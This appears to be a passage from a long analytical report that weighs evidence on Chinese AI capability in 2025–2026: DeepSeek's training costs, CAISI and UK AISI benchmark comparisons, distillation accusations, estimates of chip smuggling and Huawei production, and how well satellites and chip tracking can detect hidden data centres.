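To finish the training in the reported 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10 billion chip-seconds, each chip must have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second. That is about a third of an H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers, which Denain and Wu (2026) give as 989 trillion in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gets 23%, because DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster. Both results are believable, since Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for the pre-training of other models on H800s. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. A result above 100% would have meant that at least one of DeepSeek's figures was false.

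A comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, gives a similar result. Willison notes that it took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on about the same number of tokens. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. The two ratios match more closely than one should expect given the different chips and number formats, but the comparison shows that DeepSeek did not need any unexplained efficiency to train V3 in so few chip-hours.

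Outsiders can check the model's size because DeepSeek published the model. Epoch AI, a research institute, multiplied out the dimensions in the published configuration file and found 653 billion parameters in the experts alone, which fits the stated total. But outsiders can't count the training tokens, as Amodei pointed out. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calls the reported number close to the 13.4 trillion suggested by a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. This is weak support, since Meta used about 37 tokens per parameter for Llama. But even if DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many tokens at the same speed, the run would have cost only about $11 million.

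Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated the cost, and was more puzzled that its chips had not run more efficiently. It estimated the extra cost of turning V3 into R1, which DeepSeek had not disclosed, at around $1 million. In September 2025 DeepSeek published its own figure in Nature, which was $294,000 according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* adds that the company used 512 H800 chips. If DeepSeek's figure is right, Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high. Epoch AI had warned that it was guessing how many answers the model generated at each step, and that this guess alone could double the result. DeepSeek's figure is still a self-report, because journal reviewers do not audit a company's computing bills.

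### Rival estimates of DeepSeek's chips and spending

The arithmetic covers one training run and doesn't show how many chips the company had. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest were apparently H20s, a slower model that Nvidia could still sell to China. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost $944 million.

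The detailed count comes from a paid product of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells estimates of chip supply, so outsiders can't easily check it. In its free text, the firm is confident only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, which is a more cautious claim than the headline figure.

Others repeated the number in a stronger form. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise's *DeepSeek* suggests he confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews but corrected it in his essay, where he cited SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips and valued them at about $1 billion. He added that nobody could be certain the report was true. Because he relied on SemiAnalysis, his agreement with it is not independent evidence.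 American rules had banned sales of H100s to China from the start, which gave DeepSeek a reason not to publish a total.

Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Like the revenue figure in TRS's annual report, these disclosures are stronger evidence than a press statement. Denain and Wu compared the disclosed spending with estimates of what the companies' final training runs had cost.

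| Company | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

If DeepSeek's final run used a similar share of its research computing, the research behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million at rental prices. This estimate is rough because the three shares are uncertain and DeepSeek may differ from all three companies. But it shows how $5.6 million for a final run, tens of millions for the research behind it and $1.6 billion for all of a group's servers could all be correct.

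### How CAISI tests Chinese models

The White House has ordered the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to evaluate Chinese models. Its first report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The American models' lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That was a fair description of some results, such as those on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40.0%. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the two models were nearly level, at 89.8% and 89.0%.

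CAISI found a similar pattern that autumn in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition, 93.1% to 91.8%, and again solved 40.0% of Cybench.

CAISI (2026) published the most detailed comparison in May 2026, in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table gives the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek's model and two American models solved.

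| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Scientific problems (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
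| Three mathematics competitions | 96–100 | 92–95 | 96–97 |

CAISI combined these results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, as it would for students and exam questions. It models the chance of solving a task as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points of ability roughly triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

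CAISI estimated how far V4 lagged behind American models by finding one with about the same ability. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results instead put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

DeepSeek probably did not invent its scores, since CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond and got the same result. The difference came mostly from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. V4 also did badly on PortBench and on a version of ARC-AGI-2 whose tasks are not public. A developer can train a model on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, so the drop might mean that V4's scores on public tests were inflated. But V4 was also weak on the hacking exercises, which CAISI took from a public website, so it may instead be worse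 at long practical tasks.

Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek quoted scores for both R1 and OpenAI's o1, and o1 scored higher on six of them. This is evidence against the complaint by Patel and colleagues that DeepSeek had left out of its R1 report any benchmarks on which the model was not leading.

CAISI's figure of eight months also depends on which tests it chose and how it weighted them. It gave five subjects equal weight, but used only one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning. Those two tests and PortBench, on which V4 lagged furthest, carried half the total weight, while the mathematics tests carried a fifth. CAISI had run only some of the hacking tasks, so V4's hacking score was partly an estimate. The stated margin of error for V4, 28 points either way, does not account for the choice of tests.

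CAISI belongs to a department that wants American AI to sell, so it has an interest in finding a large gap between American and Chinese models. Committing to its tests in advance limits how far it could exaggerate that gap. It has also published findings that its minister would not have wanted. In September 2025 it reported that an American model was cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

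### Kimi K3 and the cyber tests

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, within a week of its release on 16 July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, which scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target machine, the most serious result, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

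In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in about 15% of sets of ten attempts. The network also had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

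The institutes switched off the safeguards that normally make the American models refuse such requests. This made the tests suitable for comparing the models' capabilities, but not for comparing what a criminal could get from each product, because Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Why the estimates of the lag differ

Other estimates of the lag run from a few months to a year. Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that this gap had shrunk during the year. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes closed models.

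*Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), discusses the lag, and a summary attached to a Chinese translation on the website Huxiu gives its range as 3 to 12 months. CNAS was recommending that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and either a small lag or a fast-closing one would support that advice. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released V4, according to The Cipher Brief (2026), and this admission deserves more weight than the company's favourable benchmarks.

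| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's benchmarks, as CAISI read them | V4 Pro and American models, on tests DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| DeepSeek's statement (The Cipher Brief) | Its own model and the best closed American ones | 3–6 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | about 4 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI (The Cipher Brief) | Chinese and American models | about 7 |
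| CAISI | Chinese and American models, five subjects | about 8 |
| CNAS (Huxiu) | Chinese and American models, several measures | 3–12 |

Some of these estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's two figures can both be right, because open-weight models and Chinese models are different groups. OpenAI has published an open-weight model, and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed.

The estimated lag also depends on which tasks are tested. V4 was ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and far behind it in hacking, so including more mathematics would make the lag smaller. Tests that nearly every model passes cannot distinguish between the leaders. Even on a single test, the result depends on which models are compared. CNAS reports that Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 56.2% on a test of command-line tasks, above GPT-5.2 (54%) but well below Opus 4.6 (65%).

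A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. V4 was 460 points behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, which is a gap of eight months if the best American models gain about 58 points a month, but only four months if they gain twice that. A model can match the leaders of half a year ago and still be far behind today's if the leaders have just made a large jump. This may explain why UK AISI found a shrinking gap in cyber skills while Kimi K3 still trailed the newest American models by a wide margin.

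### Third in July, ninth in September

Rankings go out of date even faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines benchmark results into a single index, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By 15 September it was ninth, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had overtaken it.

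Moonshot's Kimi K3 could fall in the ranking without getting any worse, because a model's rank also depends on what other companies release and when. One company can push a rival down several places by releasing several models. A rank also doesn't show how far apart the models are, so the third-placed model could be nearly level with the leader or well behind. Quoting the July ranking in September would have overstated Moonshot's position. Reading the fall as a Chinese decline would have been wrong too, because Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had released a better model, GLM-5.3, in August.

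### The distillation accusations

A high score shows what a model can do, but its developer may have had help. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The practice is common and often innocent, and DeepSeek openly used it to transfer some of R1's reasoning to V3. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities" against advanced American models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports the accusation and China's response. Beijing called the claims unfounded, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

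Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the claims were still contested. She noted that the agencies objected to unauthorised access and the extraction of restricted capabilities, not to distillation in general. The Chinese remark that distillation is common does not address that charge, and Beijing's denial is weak evidence that the charge is false.

The best evidence of copying would be the American companies' records of who had used their models and how. Those companies compete with the Chinese developers and want protection from them, but they can see things that no outside tester can. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Denain and Wu think MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits this, since a company that copies needs fewer experiments. Z.ai's lower share fits less well with copying. Testers found that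 its GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but a model could pick that up from the many Claude conversations on the web.

DeepSeek has denied that R1's success depended on training on rivals' outputs, while Patel and colleagues believe that some of its data came from OpenAI's models. Both claims could be true if the borrowed data was a small part of the total. Chinese developers also have a strong reason to become more efficient without copying rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

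An estimator judging whether Kimi K3 can break into a weakly defended network can ignore where its skills came from. But the accusations, if true, matter for forecasting what Moonshot will build in 2028, because the company might fall behind if American developers blocked its access to their models. A developer that relies mainly on copying will also tend to stay behind the models it copies, so a steady lag would not show that it could lead if it had more chips.

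Distillation might also produce an uneven model, strong where the original answered freely and weak where it refused. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on software exploits. American companies' public models refuse many such requests, so a developer copying them would collect few good examples. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into the model's hacking skills, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

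In September, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to Claude. If a company did this during a test, the tester would be measuring Claude. CAISI avoided this problem with V4 by running the published parameters on rented chips. The joint test of Kimi K3 may not have had the same protection, because it took place before Moonshot published that model's parameters. Moonshot has since released them, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, so other testers can now repeat the test.

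### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these tests use models that companies chose to release or show to testers. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs non-public models, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than comparisons suggest. The gap could be larger because American companies also have unreleased models.

Suppose that Chinese releases trail American ones by eight months. If, to use invented delays, American companies keep a new model for three months before releasing it and Chinese companies keep theirs for one, the gap between the best models inside the companies is 8 + 3 − 1, or ten months. If Chinese companies kept theirs for five months, the gap would be six. Outsiders can sometimes learn when a company finished a model, but a ministry that never meant to release its model would have no reason to publish the date it finished.

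A released Chinese model is still a good guide to the Chinese state's minimum AI capability, since any ministry can run it and train it further on secret data. Test scores may understate this minimum. CAISI limits how much text a model may produce on each task, and notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. A military unit that gave the same model more time, better tools or thousands of sonar recordings might get better results.

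A covert project could have a stronger model than the ones tested, since it would not show up on public websites. CNAS accepts that public information is not enough to fully assess how mature China's military AI is. However, training a secret frontier model would take many chips and buildings and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than the finished model.

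## Chips and data centres: estimating computing power that is not declared

Outsiders can try to find the hardware behind a secret AI project by counting the chips that factories make, tracking chips through dealers or looking for the data centres that house them. None of these methods reveals all the hardware, so each estimate of undeclared computing power includes a guess about the rest.

### The documented smuggling cases

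The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents so they can be added together. One unit is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, and a newer B200 counts as more than two.

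The estimate began with twelve cases that prosecutors or journalists had described. These involved about 157,000 chips with the combined computing power of about 282,000 H100s, or about a quarter of the computing power that China had bought legally or made itself. Most were small, including one that involved a college student and six chips, but two accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total.

The larger of these two involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was passing servers on to China. The indictment gives a value only for the servers that reached China in April and May 2025, $510 million, but alleges that most of the front company's servers went there. The researchers therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth had reached China.

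The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 might be in China, but nobody has publicly shown that they are. The researchers assumed that anywhere from none to all of them had arrived there. A gap in the records can have another explanation, as with Iraq's missing anthrax.

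### From detected to undetected smuggling

To get from known cases to all smuggling, Epoch AI had to guess what share of it outsiders had detected:

total smuggled = documented chips × share that really reached China / share of smuggling detected

In a rough version of the calculation, counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central assumption that 80% of the reporting is accurate lowers this to about 150,000. The final total depends heavily on the last term, the detection rate.

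| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1.5 million |
| 25% | about 610,000 |
| 80% | about 190,000 |

These are the low, central and high detection rates in the report's main text, although a footnote gives the high rate as 60%. The full simulation repeatedly drew random values for every uncertain quantity and gave a similar result, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate therefore accounts for most of the range, as the researchers also say.

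The estimated detection rate for chip smuggling is based partly on research into other crimes, which suggests that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. The estimate assumes a higher rate than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through the earlier shipments. The argument is sensible for companies that keep accounts, but it relies on analogy, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

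The American government could, in principle, get a better estimate of total chip smuggling by putting location trackers in a random sample of shipments. According to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, the authorities have secretly put trackers in some shipments, but only in ones they were already investigating. These help catch particular smugglers, but don't show how much smuggling takes place on routes that nobody suspects.

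The documented total for smuggling in 2025 could also keep rising as more cases from that year become public. Officials stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the public learned of the allegations, and other investigations may still be secret.

### Checking the estimate from the dealers' side

The researchers also estimated the number of smuggled chips from sales on the Chinese black market. They multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for chips that buyers had imported themselves. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer. If 82% of smuggled chips passed through dealers, as they assumed, the total is about 145,000 chips. A few very large dealers could make it much higher.

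Much of the evidence about dealers comes from the dealers themselves. For its study of smuggling, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. A dealer may exaggerate their stock to attract customers, and two dealers may advertise the same chips.

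The table compares the published estimates, with the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures as Epoch AI reports them.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
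| Epoch AI, from dealers | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's dealer model also follows CNAS. Epoch AI's two methods are not fully independent either, because five of the twelve cases appear in both, and the billion dollars' worth of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may overlap with the Supermicro shipments.

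The researchers combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which raised the median and accounts for some of the narrowing of the range. The low end of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either method alone. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but the range is too narrow if they share some errors. The researchers write that the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000, although their model leaves slightly more than a 5% chance that it is not.

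Smuggled chips probably made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the high end of the estimate is more than half. An estimate based only on legal sales and Chinese production would have been much too low.

But smuggled chips do not necessarily belong to a covert project. The smugglers hid them from American officials, and selling them is legal inside China, so many probably run in ordinary commercial data centres that the Chinese government knows about. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow, and chips they bought before the controls began. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022.

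### How many chips Huawei makes

China also makes its own AI chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. The same month Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025.

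Analysts generally compare the 910C to an H100, so the gap between 200,000 and 800,000 chips in one year is almost as large as the central estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

Analysts may disagree partly because they count different things. Huawei's 910C chip contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, while the older 910B contains one. An analyst who counts dies will get a higher number than one who counts finished chips. Analysts also disagree about how many dies work, how many Huawei had in stock and whether it could get enough memory.

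Suppose, for illustration, that a factory processes 20,000 silicon wafers for Huawei in a year. Each wafer holds 80 dies, making 1.6 million in all, and each chip needs two working dies. If the yield (the share of dies that work) is 20%, Huawei gets 320,000 good dies, enough for 160,000 chips. At a yield of 40%, it can make 320,000 chips. If it also has a million good dies in stock, it can make 820,000. Two experts who agree about the factory's size could therefore still disagree about the number of chips by a factor of about five.

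TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reportedly made a large number of dies for a customer that passed them to Huawei. An estimate based only on Chinese factories would miss these dies. Treating the whole stock as one year's production would give roughly the right figure for that year but too high a figure for later years, because Huawei can use each die only once.

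Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the dies quickly enough to keep them busy. Two million stacks would be enough for only 250,000 chips, however many dies Huawei had. China had hardly any domestic supply of this memory in 2025, so output depended on how much Chinese companies had bought abroad before American rules stopped the sales, and those companies have no reason to publish how much they hold.

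Kessler's department runs the export controls, and a low figure suggests they work. SemiAnalysis has a reputation to protect, but its figure is as hard to check as its count of DeepSeek's chips. The best test would be to take apart Huawei chips sold over several months. The markings on the parts could show who made the dies and the memory, though a small sample would be weak evidence of the total.

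### The lithography prototype in Shenzhen

Chinese chipmakers could make good dies more easily with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the smallest features on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never been allowed to sell them to China. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

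That December, Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had already built a prototype. According to its unnamed sources, the team included former ASML engineers, had finished the machine in early 2025 and was testing it. If that is right, the prototype existed by about the time Fouquet spoke. ASML's unmatched knowledge of EUV machines gave it little insight into what a secret laboratory had done.

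The Chinese prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. Reuters reported that the government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The precise optical parts were still a problem. ASML's history is a reason for caution, because it had a prototype in 2001 but its machines did not produce commercial chips until 2019. A Chinese team that can study existing machines should need less time, but nobody knows how much less.

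China built a prototype sooner than outsiders expected, but Fouquet may still be right about factory production. The Soviet Union likewise had a working missile years before it had many. Because the prototype prints no chips, it should hardly change estimates of China's AI chip output in 2026, but it should change forecasts for 2032 a good deal.

### Whether a large data centre could go unnoticed

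Outsiders who can't count every chip can look for data centres instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well this works for checking compliance with an international agreement on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten both work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for such agreements. They used Epoch AI's public databases, which cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

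Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. They attributed another 1.12 million to China but not to a particular company. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Locations were much harder to establish than owners, and researchers had found the buildings for only 15% of all the chips, or about three million.

The project looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a wider search could find more than the 15%. Its researchers often start from a news report and then search satellite pictures of the area. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, found a large patch of newly cleared land there and compared the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite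 Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as an independent check because permits and company statements aren't enough by themselves.

Finding data centres from images works best where newspapers report on construction and local governments publish permits, but it leaves gaps even in the United States. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to find, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Images also don't show who is using the chips inside.

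A large site is hard to hide because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, the size of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect a data centre above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide it. A site of that size has cooling equipment that would look odd on an ordinary building. Below 10 MW, detection becomes doubtful, and the number of buildings to check rises quickly. They cite an estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

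They also warn that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis using public data. Intelligence agencies, which have agents, intercepted messages and better cameras, may be able to find smaller sites. But if a state tried to conceal a site, the two researchers would not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

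Satellites that can detect only sites above a certain number of megawatts will also miss more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, an undetected 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents in 2026 and 23,000 in 2028, almost three times as many.

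Outsiders have sometimes found more computing power in China than the government had announced. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) counted more than 750 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) of projected capacity, well above official targets. That equals about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips if the calculations use 16-bit numbers, or 380,000 if they use 8-bit numbers. Projected capacity can exceed real capacity, because a company may finish a building and then fail to get the chips. Strider sells intelligence about China, so it has some incentive to report a large figure.

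Because buildings are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart recommend that an agreement mainly track chips from the factory onwards. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images, including infrared, with suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites, but accepts that these methods would work poorly against well-hidden sites.

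Tracking chips also helps outsiders estimate the maximum size of a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, leaving about a million untraced. That would be a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very high and assumes all the missing chips are in one place, but outsiders can lower it by tracing more chips, without having to find any buildings.

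### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Suppose that a hidden site exists and that outsiders have the same chance, *h*, of finding it each year. The probability that it survives *T* years without detection is

P(not found after *T* years) = (1 − *h*)^*T*

Leaving aside false alarms, a search is certain to find nothing if there is no site, so the likelihood ratio of an unsuccessful search is also (1 − *h*)^*T*.

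This example compares a large site with 100,000 H100s and a small one with 5,000. The chances of detection below are invented, since nobody has published real ones. In each case, the outsider starts with a 20% probability that such a site exists, or odds of 0.25.

| | Large site (about 130 MW) | Small site (about 6 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection each year | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of surviving three years | 0.4³ = 6% | 0.95³ = 86% |
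| Belief after three years of finding nothing | 1.6% | 17.6% |
| Belief after ten years of finding nothing | below 0.01% | 13% |

Three years of searching without finding anything should make a large undeclared site seem very unlikely, but it should barely change the estimated probability of a small one. A report that a search found nothing is therefore of little use unless it includes the size of site the search would have found.

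If good concealment cut the yearly chance of detecting the large site to 20%, the site would have a 51% chance of going undetected for three years. After three years without a detection, the outsider's belief that the site exists would fall only to about 11%.

The formula also assumes that each year brings a fresh chance of finding the site. In practice, a site that outsiders missed last year may be one that their methods can't detect. In 1960, for example, American spy planes searching for Soviet missile sites kept missing the same parts of the country. Suppose outsiders think the yearly chance of detection is equally likely to be 60% or 5%. The site then has about a 30% chance of staying hidden for ten years, because a hard-to-find site would probably still be undetected. Putting the average yearly chance, 32.5%, into the formula would give only 2%. New methods or inspections of new places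 are more useful than repeating an old search.

Outsiders may still detect a project that is split among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart discuss a training run that uses 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, which may become practical as methods of connecting distant sites improve. If outsiders have an independent 5% chance of finding each site each year, the chance that all 20 go undetected for three years is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, slightly lower than for the single large site. Finding one small site would reveal only a twentieth of the chips, but it could lead investigators to the rest.

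### The AI Futures Project on covert projects

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to inspect each other's AI data centres. According to the group's supplement, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence.

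In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The comment gives the median as 1.5 million, and a reply adds that this does not allow for later detection. Even the low end would be twice the size of the large site in the table above.

Other accounts describe the same uncertainty more simply. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips and might miss 1.5%. This is slightly above the top of the quoted range. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

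These percentages describe a different situation from the 15% of chips that researchers have matched to buildings. A small team found that 15% using public sources, whereas the 98.5% is a forecast of what two governments could do if they agreed to cooperate and had customer records and inspectors. No such agreement exists today, so the forecast is little help in estimating how much computing power is currently hidden.

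The group expects a covert project to progress slowly. Its best guess is that a project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power for research would go through the final, very rapid stage of AI development six times more slowly than they would, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same ratio applied to the next factor of ten, a project with a hundredth of the power would be 36 times slower, with a range of about 12 to 64 times. This is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly the uncertainty grows.

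AI Futures Project says its members "had different intuitions" about covert projects while they worked on the scenario and still have "substantial uncertainty". It attributes most of the uncertainty about the slowdown to not knowing how fast software is improving now, and thinks more research could improve the analysis considerably.

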